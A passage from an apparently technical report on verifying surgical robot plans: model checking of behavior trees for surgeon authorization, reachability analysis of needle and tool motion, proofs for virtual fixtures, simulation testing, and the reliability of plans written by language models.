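To check the rule, the checker must also track whether there is a path the surgeon hasn't authorized. "Generate" makes this fact true and "authorize" makes it false. The plan breaks the rule if the robot can reach "execute" while the fact is true.

The search therefore starts at "generate" and follows every transition, but does not continue past "authorize." From "generate," the procedure can move to "wait" or "reset." From "wait," it can move to "authorize" or "reset." From "reset," it can move to "prepare" or "stopped," and "prepare" leads only to "generate" or back to "reset." No new states remain, and the search has not reached "execute," so the rule holds.

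The argument also covers recovery, however often it happens. After a reset, the procedure returns to "prepare," and it can't get from there to "execute" without passing through "authorize." If the real tree handles the patches one at a time, the model needs another transition from "check" back to "prepare," but this doesn't let the procedure skip the surgeon's authorization.

Clearing old paths from the blackboard in the recovery branch helps ensure that the robot follows the path the surgeon selected. The proof doesn't depend on this step. The nine-state model can't establish that the robot follows the selected path, because it doesn't record which path is which.

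### A retry that skips the surgeon

In a hypothetical variant of the tree, an engineer puts the select leaf before the retry loop so that the surgeon does not have to answer the same question after every failure. The leaf runs once, while the loop repeats path generation and execution. If the surgeon has chosen the zigzag pattern and execution fails, the software scans the cavity again, generates a new zigzag path and marks it as selected.

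A model checker would return a counterexample like this:

| Step | State | What happens | Is there an unauthorized path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prepare | The robot scans the cavity | No |
| 2 | generate | The software writes path 1 | Yes |
| 3 | wait | The surgeon looks at the options | Yes |
| 4 | authorize | The surgeon selects path 1, a zigzag | No |
| 5 | execute | The robot starts path 1 and fails | No |
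| 6 | reset | The software clears path 1 | No |
| 7 | prepare | The robot scans the cavity again | No |
| 8 | generate | The software writes path 2 and marks it as selected | Yes |
| 9 | execute | The robot follows path 2 | Yes |

The run breaks the rule at step 9. If the first execution succeeds, the variant behaves exactly like the original tree, so a test without failures won't reveal the difference.

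A consistency check could miss the error even if it followed this run. Suppose "execute" has two preconditions, a selected path on the blackboard and authorization from the surgeon. The software satisfies the first at step 8, and the second has been satisfied since step 4. The check would catch the error only if the action library specified that generating a path cancels the earlier authorization.

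If authorizing the zigzag pattern means authorizing any zigzag path, the rule is stricter than the team intended. A model checker can't determine which interpretation is right. The strict rule seems safer here because path 2 depends on a new 3D model, which may contain new errors. Moving the select leaf inside the loop repairs the tree but requires asking the surgeon again.

### Model checking of surgical workflows

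In *Model Checking for Robotic Guided Surgery*, Mönnich, Raczkowsky and Wörn (2012) applied model checking to a robot that cuts bone with a laser. They represented the procedure as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from step to step, and translated it into the input language of NuSMV2, an open-source model checker. They could then check, for example, that the procedure initializes its hardware correctly.

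Mönnich's dissertation makes model checking the third of four checks before the operation. A program first tests whether the planning files have the right format. It then tests whether the workflow can always finish. A workflow can get stuck, for instance, if it takes one of two branches and later waits for both to end. Model checking follows because a workflow that always finishes may still perform its steps in the wrong order. The last check uses a geometric simulation to test whether the robot can reach its targets without a collision. Software translates the workflow for the model checker, but an engineer adds the temporal rules by hand.

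The dissertation's example of a rule is that registration, which aligns the patient with the images and the robot, must finish before surgery starts. The printed formula is

AG[surgery = idle U registration = exiting].

This formula isn't valid CTL, which requires an A or E for each temporal operator, because the U has none of its own. The G is also a problem because it applies the condition at every moment, so registration would still have to be "exiting" once surgery had begun. The formula A[surgery = idle U registration = exiting] is closer to the stated intention. This is a small slip in an illustration, but specifications can contain mistakes just as plans can, and a model checker checks the formula as written, even if it doesn't match the intention.

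Ulbrich, Schreiter and colleagues point out in *A Concept for Multi-Phase Incremental Formal Verification in Robotic Guided Surgery* that this earlier approach leaves out how the equipment moves. They propose doing the difficult proofs about continuous motion while engineers design the robot, which would leave simpler conditions for a model checker to test as staff prepare the operating room, when the patient's anatomy and the workflow are known. This later check would have to run automatically and finish within minutes. The paper is a work in progress that illustrates the idea with a simplified camera-holding robot, so it doesn't show how often checks of real surgical plans would finish in time.

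An engineer can check the structure of the tumor-residue tree long before any operation, so the time limit isn't a serious obstacle for this tree. It matters more when software generates a new tree or workflow for each patient.

A workflow can also go wrong because of the people in it. *A Formal Approach For Modelling And Analysing Surgical Procedures (Extended Version)* (Sandu, Borgo and colleagues, 2024) models two stages of a prostate removal as exchanges of messages and actions between a surgeon, an assistant and a nurse. Its method comes from computer security, where researchers use it to study how human error can defeat a secure procedure.

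In the cutting stage, the surgeon requests clips, the nurse provides them, the assistant applies them, and then the surgeon cuts. Each person waits for the expected message before acting. Sandu and colleagues add "mutations," altered versions of the procedure that represent mistakes, and use the model checker UPPAAL to look for violations. In one violation, the surgeon makes an internal incision before the assistant has applied the clips. They focus on human mistakes but say the same approach could include mistakes by robots.

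This is useful for plans that rely on approval, because verifying a model in which everyone behaves correctly would prove too little. But it can't measure how good an approval is. If a mutation let the surgeon select a path by accident, the authorization rule would still hold, because "authorize" records only that someone made a selection.

### State explosion

The nine-state model is small because it leaves out nearly all the data. Each variable added to a model can multiply the number of states. This growth is called state explosion, and it can make a computer run out of time or memory. The earlier example of 23 Selectors with two leaves each could succeed in about 8.4 million ways. If the plan doesn't record which leaf succeeded, the model needs only about 48 states, one for each leaf and two for the final result. If the blackboard records every choice, the successful final state alone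 has about 8.4 million possible versions.

Behavior trees make the problem worse if the model treats every visit to a node as a separate transition. BehaVerify, developed by Serbinowska and colleagues, instead treats a whole tick as one transition, which they call fastforwarding. This is possible because each node runs at most once per tick, in an order the tree determines. The method keeps every possible outcome of the tick, so it doesn't weaken the proof.

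In a 2022 paper, Serbinowska and colleagues had already checked LTL rules on a model with more than 100 nodes. In 2026 they measured the effect of fastforwarding by running BehaVerify with and without it on the same artificial trees, with a limit of five minutes per check:

| Nodes in the tree | CTL rule, node by node | CTL rule, fastforwarding | LTL rule, fastforwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 4.62 s | 0.06 s | 1.31 s |
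| 263 | 53.03 s | 0.11 s | 4.27 s |
| 519 | Over 5 min | 0.24 s | 13.62 s |
| 2,055 | Over 5 min | 2.24 s | 153.65 s |

At 263 nodes, the fastforwarding model had about 1,000 possible states and the node-by-node model had about 2²²⁷. Most of the node-by-node model's states can never occur, but it still had roughly 74,000 reachable states, far more than the fastforwarding model. These results are encouraging for surgery, since a tree with 2,055 nodes is far bigger than any medical tree described so far in this report. But the benchmark has few variables, and with fastforwarding the number of states depends on the variables, not the number of nodes. A surgical tree with 50 nodes and many blackboard variables could be harder to check.

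Rewriting the plan can also make it faster to check. Serbinowska and colleagues re-created another group's controller for a drone that flies in three dimensions, a behavior tree with more than 30 nodes. Checking that the drone stayed within its height limits took 87 seconds. Rewriting the tree to store its memory on the blackboard instead of inside the nodes cut the reachable states from about 7.5 million to 95,000 and the checking time to half a second. The other group's tool, BT2Fiacre, exceeded the five-minute limit on both versions of the tree.

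With fastforwarding, each state describes a whole tick, so the state alone may not show the order of events within it. If a faulty Parallel node started the robot and then recorded an authorization in the same tick, both facts would be true in the same state, and this sequence would satisfy the authorization rule above. BehaVerify lets an engineer write a stricter rule that refers to a variable's value at different stages within a tick.

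### What the model leaves out

The other way to handle state explosion is abstraction, which removes details that the rule doesn't need. The nine-state model has no coordinates, images or retry counter. Abstraction is safe for a "never" rule as long as the simplified model keeps every run of the real plan.

The disadvantage of an abstract model is that it can produce false alarms. The rule "F(done ∨ stopped)," where ∨ means "or," requires the procedure to end eventually. The nine-state model has at least two kinds of counterexample to this rule. In one, the surgeon never answers. This could happen, and the team can either accept it or add an explicit assumption that the surgeon will respond. In the other, the robot fails and recovers forever, which is impossible in the real tree because the Recovery node eventually stops retrying. To remove that false alarm, the engineer has to put the counter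 back in the model.

The more detailed model could also be used to find the counting defect in Hu's pseudocode, in which one slow reset can use up several retries. If the limit *C* is 3 and a reset takes four calls, the counter reaches 4 before the main procedure runs again, and the node returns failure without a single retry. Finding this defect requires both a model that includes the counter and a check that the node makes all its permitted attempts.

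A transition missing from the model is more dangerous than an extra one. If the robot's computer can restart after a crash and resume at "execute" with whatever path is in memory, the proof does not cover this case, because the nine-state model has no such transition.

The model must also match how the robot's software runs the tree. On each tick, some versions of a Sequence start again from the first child, while others resume the child that was still running. Hu's software checks only the nodes that are currently active, so it resumes. A model that restarted the Sequence would describe a robot that begins scanning again when it is supposed to be removing tissue. Serbinowska and colleagues couldn't reproduce the drone tree exactly because of this kind of mismatch. The two tools follow software libraries with different node types.

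One way to narrow the gap is to run the same model that the checker examined. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a tool that converts a behavior tree into a formal model for checking, then connects that model to the robot's real actions and sensors so it can control the robot. This removes one possible source of translation error but doesn't help with errors inside the tree's leaves, such as an inaccurate 3D reconstruction.

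### Choosing what to prove

A model checker checks only the properties it is given. The drone controller had a serious flaw that its original specification didn't cover. The drone could begin a navigation action when its battery was low, and on later ticks the tree resumed that action without repeating the battery tests. If the battery then became critical, the drone failed to land. Serbinowska and colleagues found the flaw when they added a rule about the battery. They argue that easily written rules and fast checks helped by letting them check more properties. A surgical tree could have the same flaw if it tested for bleeding before a long cutting action and then resumed the cut on later ticks without testing again.

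The authorization rule has gaps of its own. It begins with "generate," so it doesn't forbid the robot from moving before the software has generated any path. Adding "¬execute W authorize" as a separate rule closes that gap. It also allows the robot to repeat an authorized path after a failure, because no new path has appeared, even though the first attempt may have changed the tissue. If the surgeon should decide again, the specification needs

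G(execution failed → (¬execute W authorize)).

A robot that never moves satisfies all of these rules, so a specification also needs rules about progress, which can expose different errors. Serbinowska and colleagues tested a drone whose steering leaf contained a neural network. They trained two networks, one correct on all its training data and the other on 99.95 percent. Neither flew the drone into an obstacle, so both would have satisfied the rule about obstacles. But the less accurate network could repeatedly choose a useless action, leaving the drone stopped short of its target forever.

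Sometimes a counterexample shows that the rule needs to change. In 2020, Oliver Biggar and Mohammad Zamani published a framework for checking behavior trees against LTL rules. Serbinowska and colleagues, who re-created one of its examples, report that it supports only true-or-false variables. In that example, the rule required a Mars rover to hibernate successfully in a storm. The tree violated this rule because it gives low power a higher priority. Someone who knows the rover has to decide whether that priority is a mistake. Similarly, a surgeon would have to decide whether a rule such as "finish the current cut before withdrawing" should still apply when the patient is bleeding.

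*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, June 2026) shows what can happen when a specification leaves out "always." The system it describes uses language models to plan missions for farm robots, such as planting a row of seeds or measuring carbon dioxide near particular trees. One model turns a written request into a plan in the form of a behavior tree. A second model, which isn't given the plan, turns the same request into an LTL formula. A third checks whether example runs that the formula accepts match the request. The model checker SPIN then tests the plan against the formula, and the system sends any errors back for another attempt. A later section discusses who should write the rules when a language model writes the plan.

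The system attempted 14 missions five times each. It succeeded in 63 of the 70 trials and completed 11 of the missions every time. Vague wording sometimes caused trouble. The system completed one branching mission in every trial when the request was explicit, but in only two of five trials after Zuzuárregui and Carpin reworded the request less precisely.

The formulas come from a restricted form of LTL called co-safe LTL. It includes F and U but excludes G, so that a finite run is enough to show that the robot has completed its mission. This suits a request such as "measure the temperature, then take a picture," but it can't express the authorization rule or any other rule that must hold throughout an operation.

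The farm experiments show a drawback of the restriction. A request to plant 300 feet of beans, skip a row and plant bitter melon succeeded in all five trials, but Zuzuárregui and Carpin report that one farmer, apparently the one who made this request, had a field of only about 285 by 275 feet. A robot following the instruction would leave the field and could end up somewhere dangerous. They conclude that such a system also needs to verify constraints that apply to every mission, such as "always stay inside the field." The surgical equivalent would be "always keep the tool out of the protected zone."

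## Verifying motion and tissue contact

A rule such as "always keep the tool out of the protected zone" restricts the tool's position, but the nine-state model of the tumor-residue tree contains no positions. Its "execute" state is the same whether the suction tool is over the residue or against an artery. Similarly, "move to the duct" has the same precondition and effect whether the instrument passes 10 mm from a vessel or goes through it. A plan can therefore pass every check on the order of its steps and still injure the patient during one of them.

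To rule out the second case, an engineer has to model the motion inside each step, including the delay before the robot reacts and how tissue pushes back.

### Modes with motion inside them

The usual model is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite set of modes, like the states in a model checker, and continuous motion inside each mode. Geretti and Villa (2019), in *Formal verification of hybrid systems using Ariadne*, list its ingredients:

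- The dynamics are equations for how quantities such as position and force change within a mode.
- An invariant is a condition that must hold for the robot to stay in the mode.
- A guard is a condition that must hold for the robot to switch to another mode.
- A reset describes any sudden change in the quantities at the switch.

A state is a mode together with a value for every quantity, such as "approaching, 12.4 mm from the skin." There are infinitely many states, so a program can't check them one by one the way model checking does with discrete steps.

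Reachability analysis instead computes the set of all states the system could enter from a given set of starting states, *X*₀. The system is safe if

Reach(*X*₀) ⊆ Safe.

No algorithm can compute this set exactly for every hybrid automaton, so programs approximate it. An outer approximation contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. Suppose a needle must not go deeper than 10 mm. If the outer approximation ends at 9.7 mm, the needle stays within the limit. If it ends at 10.3 mm, the check is inconclusive, because the extra 0.3 mm may come from the approximation.

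To prove that a system is unsafe, the program needs a different set, in which every point lies within a small distance ε of a state the system can reach. If ε is 0.1 mm and this set includes a depth of 10.2 mm, the needle can go deeper than 10 mm.

Ariadne, an open-source program developed by the University of Verona and several partners, computes both kinds of set. *Formal Verification of Plans* (Muradore, Bresolin and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. The program divides the space of possible values into a grid, takes one cell that the system can occupy, and calculates where the system could go from there in a short time step. It also checks whether a guard allows a change of mode. It then adds any newly reached cells to its list and repeats these steps until it finds no new cells. A finer grid gives a more precise answer, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number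 of refinements, so some questions may remain unanswered in practice.

### Will the needle stop in the right place?

The Verona group applied this method to puncturing, in which a robot pushes a needle into tissue. *Formal verification of robotic surgery tasks by reachability analysis* (Bresolin, Geretti and colleagues, 2015) examines whether a sequence of subtasks planned from preoperative data would succeed despite uncertainty in the patient model. It uses Ariadne to study how control parameters and measurement error affect safety. A companion paper, *Verification of Robotic Surgery Tasks by Reachability Analysis*, compares different programs on the same problem.

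*ViSpec* (2015), a paper about a graphical tool for writing requirements, lists the subtasks of a needle puncture: the robot moves toward the puncture site, tests the tissue to calibrate the puncture, turns the needle perpendicular, and punctures with the correct force and angle. Muradore and colleagues state two requirements. The force on the patient must stay below a limit except during puncturing, and at a set time the robot must have stopped with the needle inside the target region.

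The worked example keeps only two modes, a slow approach and a perpendicular mode that begins when the tool touches the patient. The planned path runs 1.00 unit toward the patient, whose surface should be at 0.95. Because of measurement error, the surface could be anywhere from 0.95 − δ to 0.95 + δ. The guard allows the mode to change anywhere in that range, so one analysis covers every possible position of the patient.

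Muradore and colleagues search between 0 and 0.06 for the largest δ that still leaves the tool, after five seconds, in the perpendicular mode, at the right angle, and within a narrow band of sideways positions. They repeatedly halve the interval, starting at 0.03. If the outer approximation meets the requirements there, 0.03 is safe and they try 0.045 next; otherwise they try 0.015. This works because a larger δ allows everything a smaller one does, plus more. The answer is cautious, since the approximation may fail at a value that is actually safe.

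Simple arithmetic rules out values of δ above 0.05, because the patient could then be beyond the end of the planned path, and the tool would stop in the air.

The control parameters matter because the controller acts roughly like a spring between the tool and its planned position. If the tissue is closer than expected, the planned position is too deep and the controller presses the tool into the patient. Against a hard surface, and without further force control, the steady force is about the spring's stiffness times the depth error. A stiffness of 500 newtons per meter and an error of 4 mm would give 2 newtons. Halving the stiffness would allow twice the error for the same force, but the tool would follow its path less closely. It therefore makes sense to choose the controller's settings before deciding how accurate the measurements must be.

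Neither requirement covers blood vessels. A needle could pass through one on its way to the target and still satisfy both, as long as it pressed gently until the puncture and stopped in the right place. The force rule also exempts puncturing, so it doesn't limit the force as the needle enters the tissue. A real specification would need a separate force limit for the puncturing subtask and a rule that keeps the needle out of mapped vessels.

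In separate examples, *ViSpec* restates the force rule for a 30-second operation and the target rule for a 40-second operation. An engineer who copied both rules into one specification would leave the force unrestricted for the last ten seconds.

The same group later modeled a laser incision as a hybrid automaton in *Formal verification of medical CPS* (Geraldes, Geretti and colleagues, 2018). They expressed the safety constraints as questions about reachable states and used Ariadne to answer them. They also asked about efficiency and effectiveness, which safety rules alone don't cover.

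Contact is difficult for other robots as well. In *Formal Verification of Robotic Contact Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Tang and Althoff (2023) argue that testing is often insufficient because uncertainty about the contact creates uncountably many possible outcomes, and they propose reachability analysis instead.

### A tool that could slip through a corner

A proof about motion can also cover every plan a surgeon might draw for a particular robot. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues analyzed a robot for surgery at the base of the skull in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013). The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together. Before the operation, the surgeon marks off the permitted region with flat boundaries called virtual fixtures. The robot lets the tool move freely in the middle of the region, resists its movement as the tool nears a boundary,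 and should stop the tool at the boundary.

In the original version, the robot slowed all motion near a boundary, including motion away from it. This kept the tool inside the region during experiments, but it was awkward to use, so the developers wrote a new rule that slowed only the part of the motion perpendicular to the boundary:

*v*′ = *v* − (1 − *d*/*D*)(*v* · *n*)*n*.

Here *v* is the velocity of the tool, *d* its distance from the boundary, *D* the width of the slow zone, and *n* the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing into the safe region. At the boundary, *d* is zero and the rule removes all perpendicular motion. With several boundaries, the robot applies the rule for each in turn. The developers noticed an irregularity at acute angles but weren't sure whether it mattered in practice.

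Kouskoulas and colleagues first proved that a controller for a single boundary was safe if it reacted instantly. The proof was correct, but the real robot could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. In that time, a tool moving faster than about 55 mm per second would cross a slow zone 1 mm wide. They therefore redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path over the next cycle, and proved that this version was also safe for a single boundary.

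With several boundaries, the proof failed and produced a counterexample. The correction for one boundary can push the tool through another if the two meet at an acute angle. This could happen, for example, if a floor and a sloping ceiling met at 45 degrees and the tool were touching the floor very close to the corner.

| | Speed toward the corner | Speed downward |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's push | 10 mm/s | 15 mm/s |
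| After the correction for the floor | 10 mm/s | 0 |
| After the correction for the ceiling | about 5 mm/s | about 5 mm/s |

The floor correction works, but it leaves the tool heading for the ceiling. The ceiling correction then pushes the tool away from the ceiling, and so partly downward, and the tool goes through the floor. In one cycle it would travel about 0.09 mm too far, and a faster push would take it further.

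The replacement again slows the whole motion, but only when the tool is moving toward a boundary. If the tool would cross the boundary by the end of a cycle, the controller multiplies the tool's velocity by a factor *k* so that the tool just reaches the boundary. If the tool is 0.5 mm from the boundary and would move 1 mm toward it, *k* is 0.5.

This is safe with several boundaries because multiplying by *k* shortens the tool's path without turning it. Each point on the shortened path lies on a straight line between the starting position and a point on the longer path. If both ends of that line are on the safe side of a flat boundary, so is every point between them. A correction for one boundary therefore can't undo the correction for another.

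The final proof covers any number of flat boundaries in any position, so nobody has to repeat it when a surgeon draws new boundaries for the next patient. An earlier version worked only for a fixed number of boundaries, so adding a fourth to a region with three would have required a new proof. The final proof has 156,024 steps, with 140 main cases in its central part, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

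The guarantee still depends on the model. Kouskoulas and colleagues treated the factor that converts the surgeon's force into speed as constant, although it is nonlinear on the real robot. Their controller also uses the rate at which the surgeon's force will change during the next cycle. A real controller can only estimate that rate, and a sudden jerk mid-cycle could make the estimate wrong. The proof also assumes the boundaries are correct, so it doesn't rule out errors from poor registration.

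### Doing the hard proof before the patient arrives

A proof that covers every possible plan is best, but it isn't always available, because the safety of some plans depends on where a patient's vessels and nerves are. Ulbrich and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology propose a three-phase approach for such cases. A difficult proof at design time leaves a simpler condition to check before and during the operation.

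Their example is a robot that holds a camera and follows an instrument that the surgeon moves. The no-go areas are a set of points *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ in the patient's body. If *e* is the camera's position and *s* is the safety distance, the property to prove is

‖*e* − *n*ᵢ‖ ≥ *s* for every *i*,

which means that the camera is always at least *s* away from every no-go point.

The controller chooses a velocity *v*, and the camera may keep moving at that velocity for up to a time *T* before the next decision. The camera would be closest to the point *n*ᵢ at time

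*p* = ((*n*ᵢ − *e*) · *v*) / ‖*v*‖².

If *p* is at least *T*, the camera is still approaching when the next decision is due, so the condition tests the distance at time *T*. If *p* is between zero and *T*, the camera will pass the point before then, so the condition tests the distance at time *p*. If *p* is negative, the camera is moving away, so no test is needed.

In an invented case, the no-go point is 6 mm ahead of the camera and 4 mm to the side, *s* is 5 mm, and *T* is half a second:

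| Speed | Distance from the point after half a second | Smallest distance on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm/s | 5.7 mm | 5.7 mm | Allowed |
| 8 mm/s | 4.5 mm | 4.5 mm | Rejected |
| 24 mm/s | 7.2 mm | 4.0 mm | Rejected |

A program that tested only the final position would allow the fastest movement, even though the camera passes too close to the point on its way to the other side.

Ulbrich and colleagues proved, with a theorem prover and some human guidance, that this condition keeps the camera safe. The condition uses only arithmetic, so a computer can evaluate it quickly. As printed, however, it divides by zero when the camera stands still. A real program would have to handle that case separately, because the controller must be able to hold the camera still when every movement is unsafe.

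In the second phase, a model checker would test whether the condition holds for every velocity the controller could choose during the planned workflow. This seems difficult because the camera follows the surgeon's hand, so nobody knows its exact positions in advance, and the checker would have to cover a great many of them. In the third phase, a monitor would evaluate the same condition during surgery, but it could only raise an alarm.

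Ulbrich and colleagues planned to try the later phases on OP:Sense, a research platform for robotic surgery, but they report no such test. The division of labor is still attractive for plans that software generates shortly before or during an operation, because the work that needs an expert is already done by then.

### Anatomy made of points and cylinders

All these proofs replace the patient's anatomy with simple shapes, and the shapes can hide errors. A blood vessel is a tube, for example, and the Karlsruhe model would have to represent it as a row of points. If the points are a distance *g* apart along the center of the vessel, the protected zone is narrowest halfway between two of them, where its radius is

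√(*s*² − (*g*/2)²).

With a safety distance of 5 mm and points 6 mm apart, the protected radius around the vessel's center line shrinks from 5 mm at each point to 4 mm midway between points. For a vessel with a radius of 3 mm, that cuts the margin outside the wall from 2 mm to 1 mm. A proof that the camera stays at least 5 mm from every point would be correct, but a surgeon could easily take it to mean that the camera stays at least 5 mm from the center line along the whole vessel.

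*ScreamaeraX* (McClain, 2023), an undergraduate project, gives a clear example of how simplifying a shape can leave a danger out of a model. It proves that a hand-held robot for laser surgery on the vocal folds does not hit the wall of the larynx. Real larynges are complicated and differ between people, so McClain modeled the larynx as a rectangle and later as a cylinder. In the two-dimensional model, the robot may move forward only if it would still be inside the larynx after a full control cycle at top speed.

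In the first cylinder model, rotation needs no test, because an instrument turning around the axis of a perfect cylinder stays the same distance from the wall. A real larynx has an uneven wall, so the same rotation might cause contact. The proof is correct for the cylinder, but it can't reveal such a collision. McClain describes modeling a more realistic larynx as a further step.

### Rehearsal in simulation

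Engineers can test many motions in simulation instead of proving something about all of them. This is often the only practical choice when a robot's movements depend on camera images or a learned controller, because simple equations can't describe either.

Researchers can sometimes combine the two methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) describes a controller that learned by trial and error to pull tissue aside. After training, a verification program searched for situations where the controller would break a safety rule. In one analysis, the program covered the full range of two inputs, the gripper's movement in one direction and the distance to the target, while the researchers drew the gripper's other movements at random. Most violations occurred when movement in that direction was low and the distance to the target was high.

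The paper calls the result a safety guarantee, but a later review, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics* (2023), lists a violation rate of 3.07 percent for the method, so this isn't a guarantee in the sense that the skull-base proof is. Knowing where the violations are is still useful, because engineers can retrain the controller or keep the robot out of those situations.

More recent work tries to make the simulation resemble a particular room. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports a November 2026 talk by Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers build a three-dimensional copy of an operating room from recordings of the real one, so they can show a simulated robot the room from any position. In the reported example, a humanoid robot had to clear away bottles and other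 objects after a procedure. The researchers tried many variations in software, then ran a selected version on a physical robot in a mock operating room.

The method addresses problems that the proofs above leave out, such as changes in lighting or an object blocking the camera's view. A proof about the skull-base robot starts from the tool's true position, while a simulation can include the software that estimates the position and show what happens when the estimate is poor. A simulation can also show how often the robot finishes its task, which a safety proof can't. However, the article describes clearing a room rather than surgery, and it gives no success rate.

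A finite number of simulated runs can't show that a failure is impossible. If a robot completes *n* independent runs without a collision, the 95 percent upper limit on its collision rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 collision-free runs, the true rate could still be 1 percent. To show that it is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 collision-free runs, and the result would apply only to patients and rooms like the simulated ones.

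The choice of test cases can matter more than their number. If a team had tested the faulty skull-base rule only in box-shaped regions, no number of runs would have revealed the fault at the corners, because it needs an acute angle and every corner of a box is a right angle. The proof exposed the fault because it had to cover every angle.

Simulated tissue is also a model, and a robot can do well in simulation because the virtual tissue tolerates more error than real tissue. Health Data Management describes the physical test as another chance to find what the simulation missed. The test can also improve the proofs, because if the robot reacts more slowly or the tissue moves further than the hybrid automaton allows, the engineers can correct those values and rerun the verification.

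## Plans written by language models

The final proof for the skull-base robot covers any boundaries a surgeon might draw, because the controller stays the same from one patient to the next. Reusing an expert's task plan has a similar but weaker benefit. Hu used one behavior tree in all ten trials, so anything an engineer learned by inspecting it or watching it fail still applied in the next trial. When a language model writes a new plan for every patient, much less of what an engineer learns from one plan applies to the next.

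### What expert authors supplied

Careful review is more practical when a plan will be reused. If a team spends 20 hours reviewing a plan and surgeons then use it for 1,000 patients, that is 1.2 minutes of review per patient. When a plan is written for a single operation, all of the review time is spent on one patient, possibly while that patient is under anesthesia.

Reusing a plan also lets evidence about it accumulate. If a hospital runs one plan 300 times without a collision, it has good evidence about the next run. If it runs 300 different plans without a collision, it has evidence about the planner, but only weak evidence about the next plan if the next request is unusual. Even the same request can produce different plans. *From Dialogue to Execution* had a language model write behavior trees for the request "Make a cocktail" three times under the same conditions, and used the variation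 among the trees as the baseline for judging a change to its method.

An expert also brings clinical knowledge that a request leaves out. In *From Decision to Action in Surgical Autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Mirzaei and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, to choose the order in which a simulated robot should suction four pools of blood. One pool was still bleeding and another contained a clot. In the published example, the model put the bleeding pool first and the clot second, on the grounds that a clot might need special handling. When the prompt included a short guideline from an expert, the model put the clot last, because clotted blood has stopped flowing and won't spread, which a surgeon would have known without the guideline.

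An auditor can also ask a human author why a step is there, and the author can name the complication it prevents or realize that the step is a mistake. A language model can generate a reason for any step, but that reason may not describe what produced the step. In the suction example, both orders came with a plausible reason for every pool.

Planners can also recover some of the missing knowledge by asking questions. The planner in *From Dialogue to Execution* lists what the request left open and asks about it. To spare the user, three other language-model agents answer what they can from their own background instructions, which cut the number of answers needed from the user by about 27 percent. The paper acknowledges that nothing cross-checks the agents' answers. It also warns that many of the questions concern what the user wants, so an automatic answer could override the user's wishes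 without the user noticing. In surgery, questions such as what the robot should do if the anatomy is unclear should go to the surgeon.

### Experts make mistakes too

This comparison may make the experts look more reliable than they are. Hu's pseudocode for the Recovery node can use up its retries too early, and the if-then-else recipe from Hannaford and colleagues can take the wrong branch after a failed action. Surgeons also depart from good plans. *Beyond Trajectory Similarity* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found low compliance with the "critical view of safety," a widely endorsed standard for gallbladder removal that requires the surgeon to confirm certain anatomical conditions before dividing the cystic duct. A robot that reliably made this check would be an improvement, whether a person or a language model wrote its plan.

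A fixed plan can also fail when the request changes. In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in a mock operating room. In seven trials with several deliveries each, a hand-written script completed four and a language-model planner completed six. When the request changed to a different delivery order, the script failed all 16 trials and the planner succeeded in 13. The script presumably had no branch for such a change. An engineer could add one after seeing the first failure, so the test is better evidence that script writers overlook cases than that their scripts can't be corrected.

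The better argument for expert authorship is that a hospital can limit the harm from a visible flaw when all patients share one plan. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, using either one expert-written plan for everyone or a new machine-written plan for each patient, and every plan has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw. On average, 10 patients get a flawed plan either way. But the expert's plan is flawed for every patient or for none, so if a flaw causes a visible failure, the hospital can withdraw the plan after the first few patients. With new plans each time, about ten patients get flaws that may all be different, and fixing one may not prevent the next. The expert's plan loses this advantage if its flaw causes no visible failure, because the hospital would keep using it for everyone.

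### Language-model planners in surgical robotics

One of the first surgical planners of this kind was SuFIA. Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues (2024), in *SuFIA*, used GPT-4 Turbo to turn a surgeon's request into a list of steps and then into code for a research version of the da Vinci robot. It had no ready-made action such as "pick up the needle," so the model also had to work out where to move the grippers. They ran ten trials of each task:

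| Task | Setting | Successes | Planning failures | Execution failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a needle | Simulation | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass a needle between arms | Simulation | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull a vessel open | Simulation | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Insert a tube into a vessel | Simulation | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Lift a needle | Physical robot | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass a needle between arms | Physical robot | 5 | 2 | 3 |

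Nine of the 13 failures were planning failures. The model didn't rotate the gripper correctly to grasp the vessel's rim, and it miscalculated how high to lift the tube. A check on the order of the steps would probably have missed both errors, because they concern how the robot performs a step.

SuFIA prompts the model to keep checking that objects are where it expects them, and to hand control back to the surgeon when it can't find an object or work out what to do. Both safeguards depend on the model calling the right function. The surgeon also has little opportunity to approve plans. *SuFIA* reports that in the physical needle-passing trials, calls to the model took an average of 25.5 seconds out of 61.4, including calls for replanning during the task. Because the plan can change during the task, a surgeon who approved the first plan would not necessarily have approved the final one.

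Later work has mostly stayed with exercises and simulations. In *Enhanced reasoning and task planning for surgical autonomy*, Zargarzadeh, Okanlawon and colleagues (2026) tested peg transfer and a sliding puzzle, partly on the same kind of research robot. They had the model solve easy versions before harder ones. On complex tasks, this gave higher success rates and needed fewer corrective prompts than posing the full problem at once. They call the tasks "pseudo-surgical," which seems right, because much of the difficulty in surgery comes from unwritten rules, while a puzzle's rules are complete and easy to write down. A logical solver like the one in the ring exercise would therefore also suit the puzzle.

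*Medical Vision Language Models as Policies for Robotic Surgery* (Muppidi and Radfar, 2025) describes using a medical vision language model to guide a learned controller in five simulated laparoscopic tasks, with success rates above 70 percent. The model processes the scene and instructions once per attempt and passes "planning tokens" to the controller, so there may be no list of steps for a clinician to read.

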